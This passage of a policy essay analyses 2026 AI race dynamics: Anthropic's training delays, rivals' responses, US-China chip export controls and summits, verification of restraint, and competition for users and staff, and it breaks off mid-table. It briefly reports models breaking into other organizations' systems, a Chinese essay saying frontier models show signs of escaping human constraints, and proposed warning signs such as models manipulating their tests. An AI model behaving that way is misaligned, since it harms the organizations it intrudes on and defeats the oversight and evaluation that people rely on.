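Developers still kept releasing new products. Ten days after the first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", which is consistent with the first essay.

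Google's releases are weak evidence that it tried to exploit Anthropic's delay. Companies have to start training a model well before they release it, so Google had probably made the main decisions before it could have known of the delay. Stronger evidence would be a rival starting a training run earlier than planned, or moving staff from safety to capability research, after learning that Anthropic had slowed down, but outsiders seldom see such changes.

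In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If he is right, that was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, which came later. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own research, so it may lose sales but keep more of its technical lead.

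### Self-interest and other objections

Critics noticed that the timing of the warnings suited Anthropic financially. The first essay came out two months before the company listed its shares, and the second came out 11 days after the listing. The blog Tech Trenches lists earlier warnings that also came close to a product launch or a financing event. It notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the second essay, although an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

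The timing of the warnings proves little, as Tech Trenches partly concedes. Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to a launch or a funding round. The second essay also appeared too late to raise the price of the shares the company had just sold.

A leaked draft bill is better evidence of a gap between Anthropic's public and private positions. Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting the bill in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei called for regulators who could block training and deployment, and said that states should be free to go further than federal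 law. Anthropic may have changed its position after the leak, since one of its policy staff said within days that the company would revise the language on state rules. Its support for a specific bill would be better evidence of its current position than another essay.

Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of an AI video startup, argued that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. A new developer would find it harder to pay for tests, evaluators and waiting periods. But the waiting period would presumably hurt Anthropic more than a company that uses AI less in its research, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's systems. The rule would also bind American rivals close behind Anthropic, so it could preserve Anthropic's position while slowing the company down.

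Other critics think that Anthropic has done far too little. thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as "to the top", and that even the safety practices it calls the top are inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's strategy, because if rivals copy good practices when job candidates ask for them, Anthropic needs to attract candidates but doesn't obviously need the best model.

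Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. That is a reason not to pause for long, but it doesn't explain why six weeks is the right delay when he also thinks the United States is six to 12 months ahead.

### Copying a rival or reacting to the same events

OpenAI slowed down after Amodei's first essay, but it may have had other reasons. It had already paused some training in the summer, and it had its own incident in September, just before news of the shelved model. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence. Neither company could have been responding to the other's statement unless it knew about it in advance.

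A common cause could explain much of the sequence. All the training delays in it came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and both were using AI to speed up their research, so each would have had reasons to be more careful even if it had not been watching the other.

Announcement dates can also be misleading. Anthropic told investors about its training delay more than a month before Amodei presented it as part of pacing, and must have decided on it even earlier. The companies also talk privately, so one may influence another before either says anything in public.

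The developers' own explanations do little to show whether they influenced one another. Anthropic benefits from the claim that others follow its example, and its rivals have a reason to say they decided independently, particularly while they face the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit.

Evidence of copying is stronger when a rival adopts something specific. Many companies might have become more careful after the July attacks without copying anyone, but fewer would have independently chosen to give outsiders employee-like access, which Altman promised soon after Amodei did. OpenAI's footnote about Anthropic's reports is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had little to gain by crediting a competitor. Both cases involve ways of checking or documenting safety, which a company can adopt without slowing down much. There is no comparable evidence that one company's delay has led another to delay.

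The next few months could provide some evidence of how rivals respond to Anthropic's delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rivals now know this in advance, so if one of them postponed a training run and cited Anthropic's delay as the reason, the case for influence would be much stronger. If one brought a run forward instead, that would support the view that rivals exploit caution.

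## What the United States and China have done in response to each other

Governments leave a clearer record of their moves than companies do because they have to publish their export rules. The longest such record in the US-China rivalry concerns the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models.

### Four years of chip controls

Until 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. That September, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for a rethink, saying that in areas such as advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022, quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

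The first rules, issued three weeks later, required licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced ones, and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave narrower reasons than Sullivan had. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China used such technology for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses.

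Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just within the limits. Its A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia sold the much weaker H20 until April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

Chip rentals were a bigger gap in the export controls. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. But a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by a data center in, say, Singapore. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirements worldwide. The rule also covered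 the trained parameters of some closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast at arithmetic as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A company's total shipments of a chip to China couldn't exceed half its shipments to American customers. Chinese orders also couldn't delay American ones, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples.

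The US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies by May 2026, according to congressional data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But the licensed chips still weren't being shipped in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). One reason was that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, which Nvidia disclosed in August, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

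On November 16 the government restricted the renting of chips. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than the computing power of about 750 H100 chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online stores and social media (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). It also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies in embargoed countries to train advanced models at all (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). This is much broader than the aim in 2022, when the government emphasized military uses.

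### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimated China's supply of AI computing power in H100-equivalents by adding up every source it could find. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Source of chips | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
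| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting from data centers abroad | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by where they ended up, so it leaves out chips rented abroad. It finds that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent went to the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also excludes smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling.

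Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, so the November rule matters. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

Estimates of smuggling are the least reliable. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers extrapolate from known cases, so one new case can change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion of technology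 to China. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### Did the controls buy time or spur self-reliance?

The case that the controls work rests mostly on how far behind Chinese chipmakers remain. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. If it has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

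Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that banning chip sales pushes China to build its own industry, whereas allowing them would keep it dependent on American technology. He has a financial interest in this view, but Nvidia has lost market share in China. Its share fell to 55 percent in 2025 from the 95 percent it claimed before the controls, while Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Even with this growth in domestic companies' share, China may have less computing power than it would have had with free access to Nvidia's best chips.

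*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that scarcity pushed Chinese developers toward models that need less computing power. DeepSeek's success supports this, but undisclosed chips may explain some of the apparent efficiency. According to the Indian Express, a study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

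It's hard to know what China would have done without the controls. Amodei argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells, so sales only help it in the meantime. Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases support his argument, since China was turning down good chips that it could legally buy. But four years of controls may have convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable.

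Both readings could be right at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would add 10 units of computing power this year and 50 percent more each year after that. With controls it adds only 3 this year, but its own industry doubles output every year. The controls then leave China adding less computing power in each of the first five years and more from the sixth. Huawei's memory shortage suggests that any such crossover is still some way off. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years would consider the controls in this example a success, while someone who expects it in 15 might not.

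So far the export controls seem to have slowed China somewhat, though less than the gap in chips suggests. China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States since 2022, yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by only seven months on average. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* sets a realistic standard for the controls, saying they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

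### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance.

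The proposal partly copies the American approach, since China would claim a right to decide who abroad gets the best technology. But it is much milder, and China has less to withhold from an American industry that is ahead. The proposal could have more effect on what Chinese developers give away. Officials had already discussed with companies whether to restrict overseas access to advanced models, as Bharath Reddy noted in The Indian Express. Fear of falling behind would give China little reason to restrict models that American companies can already surpass, but it might do so to stop criminals from using them or to gain something to trade in negotiations.

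### What China is racing for

China's plans mostly concern using AI throughout the economy. A 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI devices and agents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment, but the purpose of such spending is harder to interpret because chips and data centers can support either factory software or an attempt to build superintelligence.

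China's use of chips is more informative. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI, and the government has discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s. If it expected superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years, it would probably concentrate its chips in one enormous project and let companies buy H200s. China could be hiding such a project, but its behavior looks more like preparation for a long economic competition.

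Some Chinese companies have other ambitions. DeepSeek openly aims for AGI, and a government can adopt a company's goal if the company succeeds. Official language has also changed. Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" over AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

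The essay makes it harder to claim that Beijing regards superintelligence as science fiction. But it doesn't show what Beijing will do, because taking superintelligence seriously can be a reason to race or to hold back.

### The race as an American story

Some scholars think the race is largely an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They add that China may start racing if the story becomes widely believed.

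Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on how companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, warned of Chinese spending while the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both companies won large contracts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cited global or Chinese competition in their advice on the government's AI Action Plan.

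The idea of a race with China also influences decisions about safety, or at least how politicians defend them. When Democrats asked for quick action on AI safeguards in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that rushing them into law would make the country "lose the race to China".

This research shows who repeated the story and who gained from it. It can't show that officials would have acted differently without the companies, and several of Biden's advisers seem to have sincerely believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Companies also use the story to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia cites the rivalry as a reason to sell chips to China, while Anthropic cites it as a reason not to.

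The Hindustan Times opinion article *Jensen Huang's Offense Wasn't Infidelity* gives the usual reply that AI matters for defense and cybersecurity regardless of who profits from saying so. It also argues that the best protection is to stay ahead, because there is no evidence China wants to cooperate. The first point is correct, but the claim about China is an exaggeration, because China had agreed two months earlier to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries are clearly rivals for economic and military power, but that doesn't establish that both are racing to build superintelligence, a claim on which the more extreme arguments for speed depend.

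### The summits of September and November

Neither government welcomed Amodei's September essay calling for pacing. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing saw pacing as an American attempt to secure technological dominance. The essay gave Beijing grounds for suspicion because Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies.

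However, the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi arrived in Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*.

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry gave a matching account (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to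 set up AI safety channel*).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The new chip rule took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails", but neither phrase comes with any terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement on military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside the vaguer wording of China's state news agency. Voice of America found no mention of a military agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

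| Subject | In writing | In speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments recorded them in September | Trump: the leader in a race doesn't "open it up" |
| Speed of development | No limit | Trump: no brakes |
| Guardrails | China's account refers to keeping AI under human control | Trump: some "joint guardrails", without details |
| Military use | Nothing | Bessent: humans must always take part in military decisions that AI makes |

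The written agreements do not slow either side down. The spoken ones would require more of both sides, but they are weak commitments because either leader can later deny or reinterpret them.

### How well a security dilemma explains this

Parts of this history look like a security dilemma, since neither government can tell what the other will use its chips for. Washington describes its controls as protection. China responds by relying more on its own chips, which gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls.

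Other facts fit badly. Sullivan may have wanted the largest possible lead for the sake of safety, but no Chinese concession short of staying behind would satisfy that aim. Trump's stated confidence doesn't sound like fear either. And a frightened government wouldn't normally approve the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to its rival. Company lobbying and trade negotiations explain that decision better than any model in which each country is a single player. Domestic politics probably influenced the timing of the November rule too. It came days after Huang resigned over affairs, one of them with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of helping China obtain chips. (Nvidia later reinstated him.)

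Racing models correctly predict that neither country would slow down alone, but the reason could be a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or disbelief in the danger. Trump's comments suggest disbelief, in which case better verification wouldn't persuade him to slow down. Xi's warnings are compatible with a trust dilemma, though he has made no sacrifice that would confirm it.

### What verified restraint would need

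The two countries could begin with measures that need little verification. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake whatever the other does. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the countries can cooperate on containing cyber incidents without trusting each other. However, disclosing a failure may reveal weaknesses to attackers. A channel for reporting incidents would also need a shared definition of a reportable incident, which Reddy suggests agreeing on along with common methods for testing models. China's latest AI safety framework supports cooperation on evaluation.

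Limits on development would require much more, starting with knowing how many chips each side has. ChinaTalk estimates that China has between 1.8 and 4.8 million, so China could plausibly declare 2.8 million while hiding another million. Some tools for narrowing this range exist. The United States already asks for on-site checks of Chinese buyers, and under the 2022 policy it can begin restricting a company if Beijing blocks a check for 60 days. Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, although it opposes a bill to make such tracking compulsory. These tools cover American chips in Chinese hands, but an agreement would also have to cover Chinese-made chips and the far larger American stock.

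Export controls make it harder to count the chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of the computing power there, and their owners can't declare them without admitting to a violation. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty, which would be unpopular in Washington.

The two sides would also have to agree on when to stop. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that they negotiate warning signs instead of a speed limit. These could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Reaching one would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified work. She says perfect verification is impossible, so the agreement should aim to make cheating detectable and leave the cheater worse off. The proposal is sensible, but most of her warning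 signs appear inside a company's own research, where counting chips won't reveal them. Outside evaluators at American companies could see some of them, but China would need a reason to believe their reports, and the United States would need equivalent access in China.

Enforcement is also missing. The United States could in principle offer chips in return for compliance and cut them off after a violation. That threat weakens as China learns to do without American chips, and Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases suggest that it is trying to end its reliance on them sooner.

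## Competition for countries, customers and staff who have not chosen a side

Washington and Beijing also compete for the uncommitted, whom Boyd advised rivals to attract. In AI, these include governments that could buy from either country, companies choosing a model, and researchers choosing an employer. They bring revenue, data-center sites and skills to whichever side they join. Rivals also compete on what these groups prefer, which could be safety but is often price.

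### American packages

The Trump administration wants foreign customers to buy complete AI systems from American companies. Its export program, first called American AI Exports, is now American SI Exports, after "Super Intelligence", the Commerce Department's new name for AI. Groups of companies offer packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* says that a package normally counts as American if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States, and that Chinese companies can't take part. The department prefers proposals for markets where its help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

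Companies had submitted 78 applications by July (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the groups get faster export-license reviews and referrals for federal financing.

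The 33 groups are sellers, so their number doesn't show whether any country has turned down a Chinese supplier. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might have made some of its sales without the program.

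A separate agreement with Qatar is more concrete. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run there, though actual purchases could be much lower. The deal includes security conditions, such as checks on customers and on remote access, so Washington keeps considerable influence over how Qatar's chips are used.

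### Chinese models and a new organization in Shanghai

China's most popular offer is its open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most widely downloaded, and the company also sells access to them through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

The Chinese government also offers countries a say in setting rules. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia also signed. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes no member of the European Union.

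The next day Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages about 36 places a year for each of the other 28 members, even if no other country got any. The organization's stated aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, are so general that a country could sign without giving anything up. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a country has taken China's side.

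### How far Chinese models have spread

Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in both monthly and all-time downloads on its platform. About half of all downloads there are of models with no clear home country. This helps explain why both countries' shares look small in a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found a wider gap between the two countries among about 1,500 leading open language models.

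Other counts measure use more directly. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a South Korean think tank's study of which models local developers adapt. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (Global Times, 2026) covers token counts from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use many companies' models. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. Both articles appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but their figures come from elsewhere.

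| What was counted | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| Total downloads of leading open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Models that South Korean developers built on | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |
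| Tokens used through OpenRouter | August 3 to 9, 2026 | 34.25 trillion | 9.17 trillion | Global Times |

The South Korean figures are the most striking. Chinese models accounted for only 1.2 percent of South Korean developers' new releases in 2023 but 22 percent in 2025, even though the country is a military ally of the United States.

Rai reported that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. It puts Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.05 billion, far above Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million.

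Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated tests can download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of people with it. Models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83 percent of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and age, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

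Scientists' choices suggest that Chinese open-weight models have spread more modestly. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million research articles for signs of which models researchers had used. Among 2026 papers that relied on one family of models, and after adjusting for factors such as research field, 37.1 percent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model. Of the papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5 percent used an open-weight model from elsewhere. Much of the growth in the use of Chinese models therefore comes from China's own researchers.

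Many developers have adopted Chinese models, but none of these counts separates governments from other users, so they don't show how many ministries depend on the models.

### What users reward

Low prices are a large part of the attraction. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, analysts at the bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60 percent of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way. Many send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese ones, and save expensive models for difficult work. Anthropic's prices then ranged from $5 to $50 per million tokens of output, so the savings could be large.

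Users also like the control that open models give them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the ability to inspect and modify a model among the reasons for choosing them. Some of these features help with safety, since outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. But the developer can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous flaw, and users can remove its safeguards.

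The demand for openness hasn't made developers more open about everything. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data received 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Training data can help outsiders find out why a model behaves badly, so users were moving toward models whose safety is harder to check.

Competition for users can change what a rival does. The head of the Chinese company Baidu had argued for closed models, but Baidu released open-weight ones in June 2025. The Stanford researchers attribute the change to pressure from successful open rivals. Amodei hopes the same kind of pressure will make rivals safer, but Baidu's users were rewarding openness. In practice, followers publish their models while the leaders keep their best work secret, so the leaders still have a lead to protect. This differs from the open publication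 in Gan's model, where every leading company shares its findings.

### A possible ban and American alternatives

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would examine them for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions on their makers. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). They didn't mention China, and they also asked policymakers not to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft in itself.

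None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia gains if thousands of companies run open models on chips they own, because many of the largest cloud companies design chips that compete with its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain if customers lost a cheap alternative. None of the three was an original signatory, though a reader of Tom's Hardware commented that OpenAI had signed later. Both camps' positions fit their commercial interests, so the letter is weak evidence on whether open weights are safe.

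An American ban would have little direct effect on developers in Seoul or Nairobi. To keep those developers, American companies need to offer comparable models. Meta and Nvidia released new open models that summer, Rai reported. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored about six points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware. Better American open models would make the United States more popular with developers, but might not make anyone more careful.

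### Pressure that drives buyers away

American suppliers also face the risk that their government will cut off their customers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

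The immediate disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. But experts in TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* advised companies to design systems that can switch between suppliers. A model already on a customer's own computers is a natural backup, and many of the best such models are Chinese. Even if the government was right about the danger, it may have given foreign buyers a reason to prefer models that nobody can recall.

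In its November chip rule, the US government threatens import restrictions and tougher export controls against countries that tolerate evasion (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). American-owned companies in Malaysia or Brazil can avoid the new license requirement if they meet reporting rules, but local companies can't. A local cloud business could easily see this as help for its American competitors.

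Whether such pressure backfires depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to a Malaysian company and the Chinese chips it can get are worth 4. The company will accept restrictions that reduce the value of the American chips by up to 6. If American models are worth 10 to it and Chinese models are worth 8, it will accept a reduction of only up to 2. Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad, so Washington can probably push harder on chips than on models for now.

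### Recruits as messengers

Job candidates can influence AI companies by turning down their offers and saying why. Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on recruits telling the rivals they turn down which practice drew them to Anthropic. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says this almost always works once a few candidates have done it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

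Recruits' stated reasons for leaving a rival push it to adopt a safety practice only if it believes them. Suppose the practice would cost the rival $5 million a year, losing a recruit costs it $2 million, and four recruits a year say they left because it lacked the practice. The rival adopts the practice because it expects to save $8 million a year. But thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If three of the four really left for higher pay, the practice saves the rival only $2 million, and it may drop the practice when its recruiting improves less than expected.

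The evidence from outside Anthropic is indirect. OpenAI's safety reports and its promise to admit evaluators suggest it copied Anthropic, but they don't show that lost recruits were the reason. The 1,171 employees who signed the July letter on pacing show that many staff care about safety, although signing a letter is much easier than turning down a job. Better evidence would come from rivals' records of why candidates declined their offers, before and after the rivals adopted a practice.

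A researcher who rejects Anthropic for a company with more chips or fewer restrictions gives Anthropic a reason to loosen its rules. Government pressure also affects competition for staff. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Kishore Khandavalli, who runs two software companies, told TechTarget that such rules could weaken an industry that depends on foreign talent.

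### How large a reward makes caution pay

A third party can change a race by giving business to the safer side. Suppose two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A group of buyers then offers business worth R to the safer developer, or splits it between the two if they are equally safe.

| | B is cautious | B races |
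|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3 + R/2, 3 + R/2 | R, 4 |
| A races | 4, R | 1 + R/2, 1 + R/2 |

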